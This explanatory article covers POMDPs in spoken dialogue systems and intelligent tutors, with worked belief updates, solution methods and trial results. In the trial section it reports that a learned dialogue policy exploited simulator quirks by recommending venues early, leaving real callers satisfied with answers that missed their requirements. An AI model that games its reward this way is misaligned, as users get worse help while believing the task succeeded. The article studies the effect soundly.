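# POMDPs in dialogue systems, intelligent tutors and assistive devices, and the safety problems of optimising them for user reward

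## What is a POMDP, and why use one to model a person?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when the decision-maker cannot see the facts that the right choice depends on. A system built on one assigns a probability to each possibility, updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Karl Johan Åström described decision processes of this kind in 1965, and operations researchers developed them further. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) then presented the approach to artificial intelligence researchers as a formal basis for planning. Since about 2000, the hidden facts have often been about a person, such as what a caller wants, what a student knows, or whether someone with dementia has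 lost track of a task.

Speech recognition errors make it hard to automate a telephone line that sells plane tickets. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, put the error rate of speech recognisers at 20 to 30% for anything beyond trivial tasks. In commercial systems then running at AT&T, the recogniser correctly identified 92.1% of answers to yes/no questions and 77.6% of answers naming a city and state. Some of the errors came from callers, who hesitate, change the subject or turn away to talk to a colleague. Recognisers attach a confidence score to each result, but any cut-off on that score accepts some errors and rejects some correct results.

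The system never knows for certain what the caller wants, but it must still act at every turn. It can confirm ("Was that Boston?"), ask for another detail, or issue the ticket. Questions take time and can annoy the caller, but issuing the wrong ticket is much worse. Companies usually settled these trade-offs by drawing a flow chart, and Williams estimated that a designer can think through perhaps 100 to 1,000 situations that way. A practical system may have ten billion possible actions. With a POMDP, the system calculates which action to take instead of following a hand-drawn chart.

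### The parts of the model

A POMDP builds on a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP describes an agent (the program that acts) moving among a set of states, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The effects of an action may be uncertain, but the agent always knows the present state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". A POMDP keeps the rest of the model but doesn't assume that the agent knows the present state.

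A very small example is enough to show all the parts. Jason Williams and Steve Young (2007), in *Partially observable Markov decision processes for spoken dialog systems*, adapted it from the "tiger problem" of Cassandra and colleagues, in which an agent must open one of two doors and a tiger waits behind one of them. In the adapted version a caller has just heard a voicemail message and wants the system either to save it or to delete it. The model consists of:

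- The states, which are the possible hidden facts. Here there are two: the caller wants to save the message, or wants to delete it.
- The actions. The system can ask the caller, save the message or delete it.
- The transition model, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of the next hidden state s′ given the present state s and the action a. Asking a question does not change what the caller wants, so here the state stays as it is.
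- The observations and the observation model, P(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of each piece of evidence o in each hidden state. After a question the recogniser returns "save" or "delete". It returns "delete" with probability 0.7 if the caller wants to delete and, by mistake, with probability 0.2 if the caller wants to save.
- The reward function, r(s, a). Asking costs 1. The correct action earns 5. Saving a message the caller wanted to delete costs 10, and deleting one the caller wanted to keep costs 20.
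- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its face value.
- The initial belief, which is the system's starting point before it has any evidence: 0.65 for save and 0.35 for delete.

A policy is the rule that selects actions. In an MDP, it can assign an action to each state. In a POMDP, the system cannot observe the state directly, so the policy assigns an action to each belief state, which is a probability distribution over all the possible hidden states.

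### How evidence changes the belief

After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = η · P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summing over every s

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The sum passes the old belief in each state s through the transition model to forecast the hidden state before the new observation is taken into account. The observation model then weights each candidate s′ by how likely the observation would be in that state. Finally, η, which is one divided by the overall probability of the observation, rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

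Suppose the system asks and the recogniser returns "delete". The weight for delete is 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, and the weight for save is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a belief in delete of 0.653. If the system asks again and the recogniser returns the same answer, the same step raises the belief to 0.868. A single recognition error therefore does limited damage, and a caller who repeats a request is gradually understood. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) counted this among the main attractions of the method for speech in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*.

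The voicemail caller's wish stays fixed, so the transition model does not change the belief in that example. Kaelbling and colleagues gave an example in which it does. An agent stands in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal, and is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. The belief shifts from one third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After another such move, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. Each update accounts for both the agent's move and its failure to see the goal. A model of a student has to work the same way, because the student may learn something between one answer and the next.

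The belief state also serves as the system's memory. If the transition and observation models are correct, it contains everything in the earlier questions and answers that is relevant to the current hidden state.

### Choosing an action, and what a question is worth

The expected immediate reward of an action is the sum of its rewards in each state, weighted by the belief: r(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a). After one "delete", deleting the message is worth 0.653 × 5 − 0.347 × 20, or about −3.7. After two, it is worth about +1.7. "Delete" is the more likely state in both cases, so a system that kept only its best guess could not tell them apart. Young, in *Using POMDPs for Dialog Management*, made the same objection to the early dialogue systems that used MDPs, which could plan ahead but could not represent uncertainty about the user.

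Immediate values do not settle what to do, because the system can also ask. The Bellman equation brings in the future:

V(b) = max over a of { r(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) }, summing over every o

Here V(b) is the most reward the system can expect from belief b onward. Each action's total is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Each possible observation o would lead to a new belief b′, so the value of what follows is the average of V(b′) over all possible observations, weighted by how likely each one is. The best action is the one with the highest total.

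For a single message, without discounting, the figures can be worked out by hand. Those in the last column are for a system that asks one question and must then save or delete the message.

| Answers so far | Belief in "delete" | Save now | Delete now | Ask once, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | −0.25 | −11.25 | −0.83 |
| One "save" | 0.168 | +2.48 | −15.80 | +1.48 |
| One "delete" | 0.653 | −4.80 | −3.67 | −0.67 |
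| Two "delete" | 0.868 | −8.03 | +1.71 | +0.71 |

After one "delete", asking again is clearly better than acting. The system's best expected reward is −3.67 without another answer and +0.33 with one, before subtracting the penalty of 1 for asking. The difference of 4 is the value of the information. Kaelbling and colleagues stated the general condition that accepting a penalty to reduce uncertainty makes sense only when the information is worth more than the penalty. A POMDP needs no separate rule for this because it treats questions as actions, and the Bellman equation compares all actions on the same scale.

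After two "delete" answers, deleting at once becomes better than asking again. If the system could ask only one more question before it had to choose, the answer wouldn't change its choice, because deleting would be the less bad option even after a "save" answer. Allowing two more questions raises the value of asking to about 1.28, which is still less than the 1.71 from deleting at once.

The best action in the row for no answers is less obvious. If the system can ask only one question, it should save the message immediately, because saving is worth −0.25 and asking is worth −0.83. But if it can ask again whenever the first answer is "delete", the value of asking rises to about +0.30, so it should ask. A rule based on one step of lookahead would still save the message, because it leaves out the second question.

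How careful the system is depends on the reward function. Suppose the designer sets the penalty for a wrongful deletion at 5 instead of 20. After a single "delete", deleting now has an expected reward of +1.53, compared with +0.53 for asking once more. The system therefore deletes at a belief of 0.653, with about a one-in-three chance of destroying a message the caller wanted. Only the penalty has changed, not the recogniser or the caller, and the mathematics doesn't determine which penalty is right.

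The best policy also depends on how reliable the observations are. In the tiger problem, the agent can listen at the doors before opening one. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when listening locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time, the agent does best to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. At 65% accuracy, the difference must be five.

### What the model gains, and what it takes for granted

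Williams described a test of the approach on simulated travel bookings. Callers wanted to travel between two of three cities, which gives six possible goals. Combining these with nine dialogue histories, 18 things a caller might say and a marker for the first turn gives 1,944 states. The system gained 10 points for the correct ticket, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 1 for each question. The test compared the POMDP with an MDP trained on the same rewards, which kept a single guess about the caller's goal and updated it with every new recognition result. Both did worse as recognition errors became more frequent, but the POMDP's lead over the MDP widened. The POMDP showed a similar advantage over three hand-written controllers modelled on commercial practice.

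This is good evidence that tracking uncertainty helps when the model of the caller is accurate. We can learn little from it about real callers, because the simulation used simple assumptions about them (for instance, that a caller's goal never changes) and the POMDP planned with those same assumptions.

The theory has the same dependence. Kaelbling and colleagues conceded that the reward r(b, a) "may seem strange", since the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. They answered that the belief comes from correct models of the world, so it matches the true probabilities and the expected reward is real. When the user is a person, the observation model is a claim about how someone with a given wish will sound or behave, and that claim may be wrong. Suppose the recogniser handles one caller's accent badly and returns "delete" 40% of the time when that caller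 wants to save, while the model assumes 20%. After two "delete" answers, the system still computes a 0.868 probability that the caller wants to delete, and an expected reward of +1.71 for deleting. The true probability is 0.62, and deleting loses 4.4 on average. The update also treats the second answer as independent evidence, although a recogniser that has misheard a voice once may well mishear it the same way again.

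### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Solving a POMDP means finding the best action for every possible belief. Even with two hidden states there are infinitely many beliefs, since the probability of "delete" can be any number from 0 to 1. Exact methods handle this by working with conditional plans, such as "ask; if the answer is 'save', save the message; otherwise ask again". The value of any one plan, plotted against the belief, is a straight line. For example, the value of deleting at once is −20 when the system is certain the caller wants to save, and rises to +5 when it is certain the caller wants to delete. The best achievable value at each belief is the highest line at that point, so a finite set of lines is enough to give the best value at every belief.

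The difficulty is that the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. A plan consists of a first action and a shorter plan for each possible observation. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most are never the best choice at any belief, so an algorithm can discard them, but identifying them takes a lot of computation. Kaelbling and colleagues designed a method that avoids generating most of the useless plans, but reported that even this became impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations. The toy travel system has 1,944 states. In a moderately sized real dialogue system, according to Young and colleagues, the states, actions and observations can each number more than ten billion, and a computer cannot list the transition probabilities.

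Working systems therefore use approximations. Some compress the model, for instance by splitting the dialogue state into separate factors. Others compute an approximate policy by finding good actions for a limited number of beliefs and extending them to the rest. Williams's travel system used 500 sampled beliefs, and later "point-based" solvers of this type have handled problems with millions of states.

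The simplest version, which Young described, lays a grid of points over the space of beliefs and finds the best action at each point. At run time, the system takes the action of the point nearest its current belief. That action can be wrong when the belief falls between points. Suppose a voicemail system has grid points at beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 in "delete", and the best action is to ask at the first and delete at the second. A belief of 0.75 is closer to 0.9, so the system deletes the message, for an expected loss of 1.25. Asking once more would have cut the expected loss to about 0.63. Adding points near the belief where the best action changes would correct the error, provided the designer knows where that belief is.

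## How does a spoken dialogue system work out what a caller wants?

A dialogue system gets nearly all its evidence about a caller from a speech recogniser, and that evidence is unreliable. Young and colleagues put word error rates at 15 to 30% in many everyday settings, such as public places and cars. A single error can ruin a call. Williams reproduced a conversation in which CMU Communicator, a flight-booking system, asked for the caller's full name and misrecognised the answer as "Athens in Akron". It then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece, and repeated the question when the caller said "neither". When the caller gave in and said "Georgia", the system began to book a flight from Athens, and the caller had to start over.

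There were two good reasons in the conversation to doubt "Athens". People rarely answer a question about their name with a city, and "neither" counted against both cities. A POMDP can use both clues, but researchers took most of a decade to make one work for conversations of realistic size.

### From flow charts to POMDPs

The MDP, which Levin and Pieraccini proposed for dialogue in the late 1990s, was the first replacement for the hand-drawn flow chart. It treats the current state of the conversation as known. NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, was an early test of the method with people. Its first results appeared in 2000, and *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) gave the full account. NJFun had to learn when to let callers speak freely ("How may I help you?"), when to ask for one item at a time, and when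 to confirm what it had heard. It had two sensible options in each of 42 situations, which makes 2⁴² possible policies, or more than four trillion.

In the training phase, 54 AT&T employees phoned the system to carry out six set tasks, and the system chose between the options at random. From the 311 complete dialogues, the researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and used those frequencies as the transition model. The reward was +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. The researchers then used a standard algorithm to compute the best policy. This policy opened with the free question and used more restrictive wording if it had to ask again. It asked callers to confirm their answers mostly when the speech recogniser's confidence score was low, with a different threshold for each kind of information.

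Another 21 employees tried this policy in 124 dialogues. The completion rate rose from 52% to 64%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). A more lenient score that gave partial credit did improve significantly, but the callers' own ratings did not. The 52% was also a weak baseline, since it came from random choices. The random version did better on the first two of the six tasks, so the learned policy may suit people who have had some practice.

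NJFun's state recorded how confident the recogniser was about a piece of information, but not what else the caller might have said. In one training dialogue, a caller asked for a historic site in Stanhope, and the recogniser's output contained "zoo", "historic sites" and "Stanhope". NJFun asked whether the caller wanted a zoo. When the caller said no, it read out a list of activities and began again. It never recovered the town and ended by offering historic sites from anywhere in New Jersey. With a belief state, the caller's "no" would have immediately shifted probability from the zoo to the historic site.

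In 2000, Roy, Pineau and Thrun used a POMDP for dialogue on a nursing-home robot. A group at Microsoft Research in China followed with a talking tour guide to the Forbidden City, described in *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2013), a paper that dates from 2001. Each state in the model specified whether the visitor wanted to see a place or ask about it, whether the place was a hall or a gate, whether the question concerned its height or its size, and which of five hidden conditions, such as silence or overheard speech, described the equipment and surroundings. This gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 states. The model also had 18 actions and 25 observations, and the exact algorithms could not solve even this small problem.

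Zhang and colleagues therefore compared several approximations in a simulation of 10,000 steps. The best, which calculated values at selected beliefs, collected a total reward of 28,986. Another, which assumed the system could see the true state, collected 5,454. Under that assumption more information has no value, so the system never asked visitors to repeat anything or to state what they wanted, and relied instead on confirmations, which carried a smaller penalty. When the group made the simulation noisier, the totals fell to 12,407 and −1,541. These figures support planning with uncertainty, but the simulated visitors followed the same hand-set probabilities that the planner used, and the group had not yet tried the policies on people.

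### What the system keeps track of

Williams and Young's 2007 model divides the hidden state of a conversation into three parts, and most later systems kept broadly to that division:

- The goal, g, is what the caller wants from the whole call, such as a cheap Italian restaurant in the north of the city.
- The last utterance, u, is what the caller really said, as opposed to what the recogniser returned. The system stores it as a "dialogue act", a short code for its meaning. "I'd like an Italian somewhere near Trinity College" becomes inform(food=Italian, near=Trinity).
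- The history, h, records which items the caller and the system have already discussed or confirmed.

With the state in three parts, the general belief update from the previous section becomes:

b′(g′, u′, h′) = η · P(o′ | u′) · P(u′ | g′, a) · Σ P(g′ | g, a) · Σ P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a) · b(g, h)

The first sum runs over every earlier goal g and the second over every earlier history h. The formula contains four models, each describing the recogniser, the caller or the conversation.

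The observation model, P(o′ | u′), gives the probability of the recogniser's output for each thing the caller might have said, so it describes the recogniser's mistakes. The user model, P(u′ | g′, a), gives the probability that someone with goal g′ will say u′ after the system's last action. P(g′ | g, a) gives the chance that the caller has changed their mind, which many systems set at or near zero. P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a) updates the record of the conversation. Thomson and Young (2010), in *Bayesian update of dialogue state*, judged that three values for each item would normally be enough: nothing said, mentioned, and "grounded" (roughly, established by both sides).

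The user model would have helped with "Athens in Akron", because it takes into account the question the caller was answering. Suppose the system asks which part of town the caller prefers, and the recogniser's output fits "no" with a weight of 0.55 and "north" with 0.45. If callers answer that question with "no" 2% of the time and "north" 25% of the time, the update multiplies 0.55 by 0.02 and 0.45 by 0.25. After rescaling, "north" has a probability of 0.91. Young's *Still Talking to Machines (Cognitively Speaking)* describes this filter as extremely effective at reducing errors, especially in noise.

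The division also saves a lot of computation. In Williams's toy travel system, six goals, 18 utterances and nine histories make 972 combinations, leaving aside the marker for the first turn. A single table of transition probabilities would need about 945,000 entries for each system action. Separate tables need 36 for the goal, 108 for the utterance and 8,748 for the history, fewer than 9,000 altogether.

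### Using the recogniser's second guess

Recognisers can return an N-best list, which contains several hypotheses with a score for each. A flow chart or an MDP normally uses only the top hypothesis, but a belief update can use them all, so the correct one can end up as the most probable even if it never ranks first. Suppose a caller wants to fly to Boston, the three possible cities start out equally likely, and the system asks three times. Each score in this example represents how well the recogniser's output fits a city.

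| | Austin | Boston | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the first answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Belief after it | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Scores for the second answer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Belief after it | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Scores for the third answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Belief after it | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

A system that used only the recogniser's top guess would have recorded Austin, Houston and Austin. The belief favours Boston after two answers because Boston is the only city that fits both reasonably well. This works because the recogniser made a different mistake the second time. If it had returned the first set of scores twice, the belief in Austin would have risen to 0.60, and further repetition would have raised it more.

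The list is more useful the more often it contains the right answer. Thomson and Young built a simulated recogniser for their experiments. In a typical run of 1,000 dialogues at the error setting they used most, the top hypothesis was 80.9% accurate, while the most accurate hypothesis on each list was 96.3% accurate. The rest of the list could therefore correct most of the errors in the top hypothesis.

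### Two ways to shrink the set of goals

Splitting the state into three parts still leaves too many possible goals. Thomson and Young's tourist information system let callers describe a venue by nine features, including its type, area, price range and food. If each feature had only ten possible values, there would be a billion goals. Steve Young's group at Cambridge built two systems that simplify the goal in different ways.

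The Hidden Information State system, or HIS, groups goals that cannot be distinguished on the evidence so far. At the start of a call, all the goals are in one group, called a partition. If the recogniser returns "Italian", the system splits the partition into goals that include Italian food and goals that do not. If 10% of callers want Italian food, and the recogniser returns "Italian" for 60% of them and for 5% of everyone else, the probability of the Italian partition rises from 0.10 to 0.57. This update takes one calculation per partition, however many goals each contains. The system splits a partition again only when something new comes up in the conversation.

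Young reported that HIS usually kept between 300 and 3,000 partitions active. Their number grows exponentially with the length of the call unless the system merges some of them. The obvious method, folding each unlikely partition back into the one it came from, can lose a likely fact. "Italian" may be likely overall even though its probability is spread thinly over dozens of partitions that differ in price and area. Gašić and Young solved this by first adding up each value's probability across all the partitions, then merging partitions only where they differ on an unlikely value. Their version can handle calls of any length.

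HIS also assumes that callers seldom change their goals, but real callers do. In a logged call to the Cambridge system, a caller asked about Indian restaurants in the Cherry Hinton district, then asked for Chinese ones. The system recommended a restaurant in the riverside area, and the caller had to say "No I want Cherry Hinton".

The second system, Bayesian Update of Dialogue State (BUDS), keeps a separate probability distribution for each feature, or "slot". It links the slots in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables depend directly on which others. In a simple version, the food and the area both depend on the type of venue but not on each other. For nine slots with ten values each, the system stores nine short lists of probabilities, plus tables for the links, instead of one list of a billion. The network can also switch slots on and off. The food slot mostly takes the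 value "not applicable" while a hotel seems likely, and becomes relevant as the evidence for a restaurant grows.

An algorithm called loopy belief propagation updates the network. Each node repeatedly sends its neighbours numbers that summarise its evidence, and the estimates settle after a few rounds. The results are approximate, but two further shortcuts make the algorithm fast enough for live conversation. A call mentions only a few of the values in any slot, so BUDS treats the rest as one group, which usually leaves two or three cases per slot. It also assumes that a caller is equally likely to switch to any other value, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of values rather than its square.

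BUDS leaves out real connections. If most of a town's restaurants are in the centre, a network without a link between food and area can't take account of that. HIS can represent any such connection, but only among the goals it has kept. BUDS allows callers to change their minds and never discards a value completely. According to Young, the two systems usually performed about equally well in tests, so neither kind of approximation seems to have given a decisive advantage.

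### Learning what to say

A detailed belief is useful for tracking what a caller wants, but choosing a reply takes much less information. In Young's example, a cheap hotel in the east of the city has a probability of 0.65 and a cheap hotel in the west has 0.21. A cheap Italian restaurant, a cheap bar and an expensive hotel, all in the east, share most of the remainder. These add up to a probability of 98% that the caller wants somewhere cheap and 87% that they want a hotel, but only 78% that they want the east. The sensible next step is to ask about the area, whichever two areas are involved.

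POMDP dialogue systems track the belief in the full "master" space and choose actions in a much smaller summary space. A typical summary contains 5 to 25 features, such as the probabilities of the top two goals and the number of matching venues in the database. There are usually 20 to 30 summary actions, and they leave out details such as which area to confirm. Once the policy has selected an action such as "confirm the area", a simple rule fills in the most likely value and turns the action into "You want somewhere in the centre?"

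Sometimes the chosen action makes no sense in the full space, such as recommending a venue before the system has found one. HIS then moves to the next-best action, such as confirming a detail. Designers can also remove actions in advance. For example, a bank could require a password before any transfer. A smaller set of actions makes learning faster, but the designer may also remove the action that would have been best.

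HIS learns its policy by dividing the summary space into 750 to 1,000 regions and recording the average reward that follows each action in each region. It usually takes the action with the highest average, but sometimes takes a random one to find out whether another works better. Young and colleagues reported that this needs about 100,000 simulated dialogues.

BUDS replaces the regions with a formula for the probability of each action:

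π(a | b, θ) = exp(θ · φₐ(b)) / Σ exp(θ · φₐ′(b)), summing over every available action a′

Here φₐ(b) lists the features of the belief that matter for action a, and θ lists the weights the system has to learn. Multiplying the two gives each action a score, and the formula converts the scores into probabilities. Three actions with scores of 2, 1 and −3 get probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The system therefore tries the second action fairly often and the third hardly ever, whereas purely random experiments would use as many calls on the third as on the second.

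The system learns the weights with an algorithm called natural actor-critic, which alternates between two steps. The critic step takes a batch of completed dialogues and fits this equation to them:

R ≈ J + w · Σ ∇ log π(a | b, θ), summing over the turns of the dialogue

R is the total reward of a dialogue, and J is the expected total reward at the start of a call. The gradient ∇ log π shows how a small increase in each weight would have changed the probability of the action the system took. A large positive entry in w therefore means that increasing the corresponding weight would have made the better dialogues more likely. In the actor step, the system moves θ a little in the direction of w and starts a new batch. The algorithm is called "natural" because it measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, not by how much the weights change.

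This also takes around 100,000 dialogues, and Thomson and Young used 250,000. At three minutes each, 100,000 calls would take 5,000 hours. Training therefore relied on a user simulator, a program that plays the caller, even though a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's quirks.

Gaussian processes reduced the number of dialogues needed for training by a factor of ten or more. A Gaussian process estimates the value of an action from the results of similar actions in similar beliefs, and gives a margin of error with each estimate. The designer chooses a function, called the kernel, that defines what counts as similar. Each call improves the estimates for many related situations, and the system can experiment with the actions whose values are least certain. Young and colleagues noted that this had made it possible to train a policy entirely through conversations with people.

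### How well the systems worked

Thomson and Young compared two versions of BUDS with two MDP systems that a colleague had worked hard to make competitive. Each pair had one system with a hand-written policy and one with a learned policy. They ran each system on 5,000 simulated dialogues at each error rate, and each dialogue scored 20 points if it succeeded, minus one point per turn. With few errors, all the systems scored about the same. As errors increased, BUDS scored higher than the MDP systems, and its learned policy did better than its hand-written one.

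Another version of BUDS, which used only the recogniser's top hypothesis, still beat the MDP systems, so using probabilities helps even without the longer list. Using the full list clearly improved performance further. However, these results favour the learned policy, because it was trained on the same simulator that was used to test it.

The trial with people gave a less clear result. Thirty-six native English speakers looked for venues that met given requirements, while the researchers added low, medium or high noise to their speech. Each system handled 108 dialogues.

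| System | Task completed | Caller believed it was completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUDS, hand-written policy | 84% | 84% | 11.8 |
| BUDS, learned policy | 75% | 88% | 8.9 |
| MDP, hand-written policy | 65% | 78% | 7.1 |
| MDP, learned policy | 66% | 81% | 7.0 |

The trial gives clear evidence that tracking a belief helps, since the two hand-written policies differ by 19 percentage points, about three times the standard error of the difference. The evidence for policy learning is much weaker. The learned BUDS policy's task completion rate was nine points lower than the hand-written one's, although a gap of that size could be chance in a trial this small. The trial was also too small to show whether BUDS gained more as the noise increased, since each system had only 36 dialogues at each noise level.

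Callers nevertheless reported a higher success rate for the learned BUDS policy than for the other three systems. Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the policy sometimes recommended a venue before the caller had stated every requirement. The simulated caller always came back with the missing requirements, so recommending early did little harm in training. People often accepted the recommendation and hung up satisfied with a venue that did not meet their instructions. But early recommendations can't fully explain why callers overestimated success, because they overestimated both MDP systems by a similar amount, including the one with a hand-written policy.

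HIS went through a similar trial in February 2008, with 36 people in noisy conditions and an average error rate of 25%. It was more robust than an MDP system that kept only the most likely state. In both trials, the callers were test subjects carrying out tasks for the researchers, so they didn't need the answers themselves.

The Let's Go service in Pittsburgh offered a better test. Carnegie Mellon University ran it to give bus information to the public by telephone outside office hours, when no human agents were available. Its callers had real journeys to make, and many rang from mobile phones in noisy places. In 2010 the university let other research groups substitute their own systems, after students had checked that these were robust enough for the public. Two of the systems that went live used POMDPs.

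Both POMDP systems succeeded more often than the university's own hand-coded system when word error rates were high. Young and colleagues wrote in one passage that the POMDP systems did consistently better, but in their fuller discussion of the results they put the hand-coded system slightly ahead at low error rates. The second account is more plausible, because the university had spent years refining its system, while the POMDP systems had taken very little time to build.

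That makes Let's Go the best evidence that the approach works for real callers, but the trial doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the belief state, because it compared complete systems that differed in more than their dialogue managers. It also plotted success against word error rate, which can mislead because a system's questions affect how people answer, and therefore how many errors the recogniser makes. If one system asks simple questions and gets clear answers from most callers, the calls in which it still has a high error rate will be unusually difficult, and a comparison at that error rate will understate its performance. Thomson and Young had preferred to compare systems under equal noise for this reason.

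### Does a language model need a belief state?

In 2013 Young and colleagues thought commercial use of POMDP dialogue systems was probably still some way off. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since taken over much of the work these systems divided among a decoder, a dialogue manager and a sentence generator. Designers no longer need to list every slot and value in advance. Conversation still fits the definition of a POMDP, but a chatbot usually works from the text of the conversation, without a separate table of probabilities for what the user might want.

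In principle, a language model loses nothing by working from the conversation itself, because a belief state only summarises that conversation. An explicit belief state could still be useful in practice. If a recogniser passes on only its best transcript, the Boston caller's answers arrive as "Austin, Houston, Austin", and a language model that reads them has no sign that Boston was ever a possibility. Models that take in the audio directly may avoid this. Explicit probabilities could also help in deciding when to ask a question. The calculation in the previous section, which weighs the drawback of asking against the value of the answer, requires a probability for each thing the user might mean. A language model can ask good clarifying questions without that calculation, but its designer then has no figure to check when it asks too often or acts too soon. The Cambridge and Pittsburgh trials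 don't show whether explicit probabilities would improve a language model's answers, because they compared hand-written managers, MDPs and POMDPs.

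## How does a tutoring system estimate what a student knows, and does planning with that estimate help?

A tutoring system has to estimate what a student knows while its own questions and explanations are meant to change that knowledge. In a dialogue system, by contrast, a caller's wish usually stays the same while the system works out what it is.

Researchers worked on this problem before POMDPs had a general theory. Richard Smallwood's 1962 dissertation on teaching machines used decision processes to choose what each student saw next, and he tried the method on students. His doctoral student Edward Sondik wrote the 1971 dissertation on how to plan in POMDPs, and said that Smallwood's results on teaching had prompted it.

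The tutoring version of the model has these parts:

- The hidden state is what the student knows, usually a list of skills that are each either learned or not.
- The actions are teaching activities, such as setting a problem, showing a worked example or giving a quiz.
- The transition model gives the chance that an activity teaches the student something. In some versions it also gives the chance of forgetting.
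- The observation model gives the chance of a correct answer for each state of knowledge. Students guess and make careless mistakes, so an answer is only noisy evidence.
- The reward function usually counts skills learned and subtracts time spent, rather than counting correct answers, which a tutor can get by asking easy questions.

### How one answer changes the estimate

The best-known model of this kind is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. It tracks each skill separately, using four probabilities. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of knowing how to add fractions before the first problem. A student who knows the skill gets a problem wrong 10% of the time (a "slip"), and one who doesn't gets it right 20% of the time (a "guess"). After each problem and its feedback, a student who lacked the skill has a 30% chance of having learned it.

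If the student answers correctly, Bayes' rule gives:

P(knows the skill | correct) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

That is the chance the student knew the skill when answering. The student may also have learned it from the problem, so the system adds 30% of the remaining 0.25 to get 0.825.

After a wrong answer, the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.52, or 0.077, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.354. The update accounts for the answer first and the learning second, the reverse of the order used for the voicemail caller, because the answer depends on what the student knew before the practice had any effect.

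| Answers so far | Knew it when answering | Knows it now |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| Correct, correct | 0.955 | 0.968 |
| Wrong | 0.077 | 0.354 |
| Wrong, correct | 0.711 | 0.798 |
| Wrong, correct, correct | 0.947 | 0.963 |

Tutoring systems commonly set problems on a skill until the estimate passes 0.95, then move on. With these numbers, two correct answers in a row are enough, even after an early mistake.

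This rule uses the belief state but does no planning. Suppose a problem takes one minute and a learned skill is worth ten minutes of the student's time. At 0.825, another problem adds 0.0525 to the chance that the student knows the skill, which is worth about half a minute. A planner would therefore stop, while a tutor following the 0.95 rule would set another problem. At 0.354, another problem is worth almost two minutes, so both would continue.

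The model can also be badly wrong about a student who is stuck. If the student gets every problem wrong, the estimate falls towards 0.343 but never below it, because the model gives each failed attempt a 30% chance of teaching the skill. The tutor keeps setting problems that aren't helping. Researchers call this "wheel-spinning", and some have built detectors for it so that a teacher can step in.

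The four probabilities are estimated from other students' answers. Nobody can observe when a student learns something, so the fitting algorithm has to estimate the hidden states and the probabilities together. The fitted probabilities describe an average student, and their errors may affect some students more than others.

### Planning the next activity

Knowledge tracing gives a tutor a rough estimate of what a student knows. *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues, 2016) used a similar estimate to plan ahead. Its tutor could show an example, set a quiz without revealing the answer, or ask a question and then give feedback. The tutor planned these activities to teach a concept in the least total time, based on how long students take over each one.

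In the model, the belief update depends on the type of activity. An example uses only the transition model, because it can change what the student thinks but produces no answer. A quiz uses only the observation model, because it produces an answer but teaches nothing. A question with feedback uses both, in the same order as knowledge tracing.

In one task, students had to work out a code in which the letters A to F stood for the numbers 1 to 6, using equations such as A + B = 5. If each letter has a different number, there are 720 possible codes. The equation A + B = 5 leaves 96 of them, and a second equation, A + C = 3, leaves 12.

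What a student makes of the second equation depends on how much of the first they remember. Rafferty and colleagues tried three models of the learner:

- The memoryless learner holds one guess at a time. If an equation contradicts the guess, the learner picks a new one that fits that equation and ignores the earlier ones. After the second equation, a learner who has to pick again is choosing among 48 codes, and only a quarter of those fit the first equation as well.
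- The learner with memory also holds one guess, but a new guess has to fit the earlier equations that the learner still remembers.
- The continuous learner keeps a probability for every code and removes those that an equation rules out. With perfect memory, this learner would be down to the 12 codes.

All three models allow for noise. Learners sometimes give an answer that doesn't match what they believe, and sometimes ignore new evidence.

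The tutor chooses an activity with a forward search, which applies the Bellman equation for a limited number of steps and counts the time each activity takes as a negative reward. At the depth limit, it uses a rough estimate of how much teaching remains. The search grows quickly, so the tutor considers only a random sample of examples at each step. Even if it samples five equations and can use each in three ways, it has 15 activities to compare at each step and 3,375 sequences over three steps, not counting the student's possible answers.

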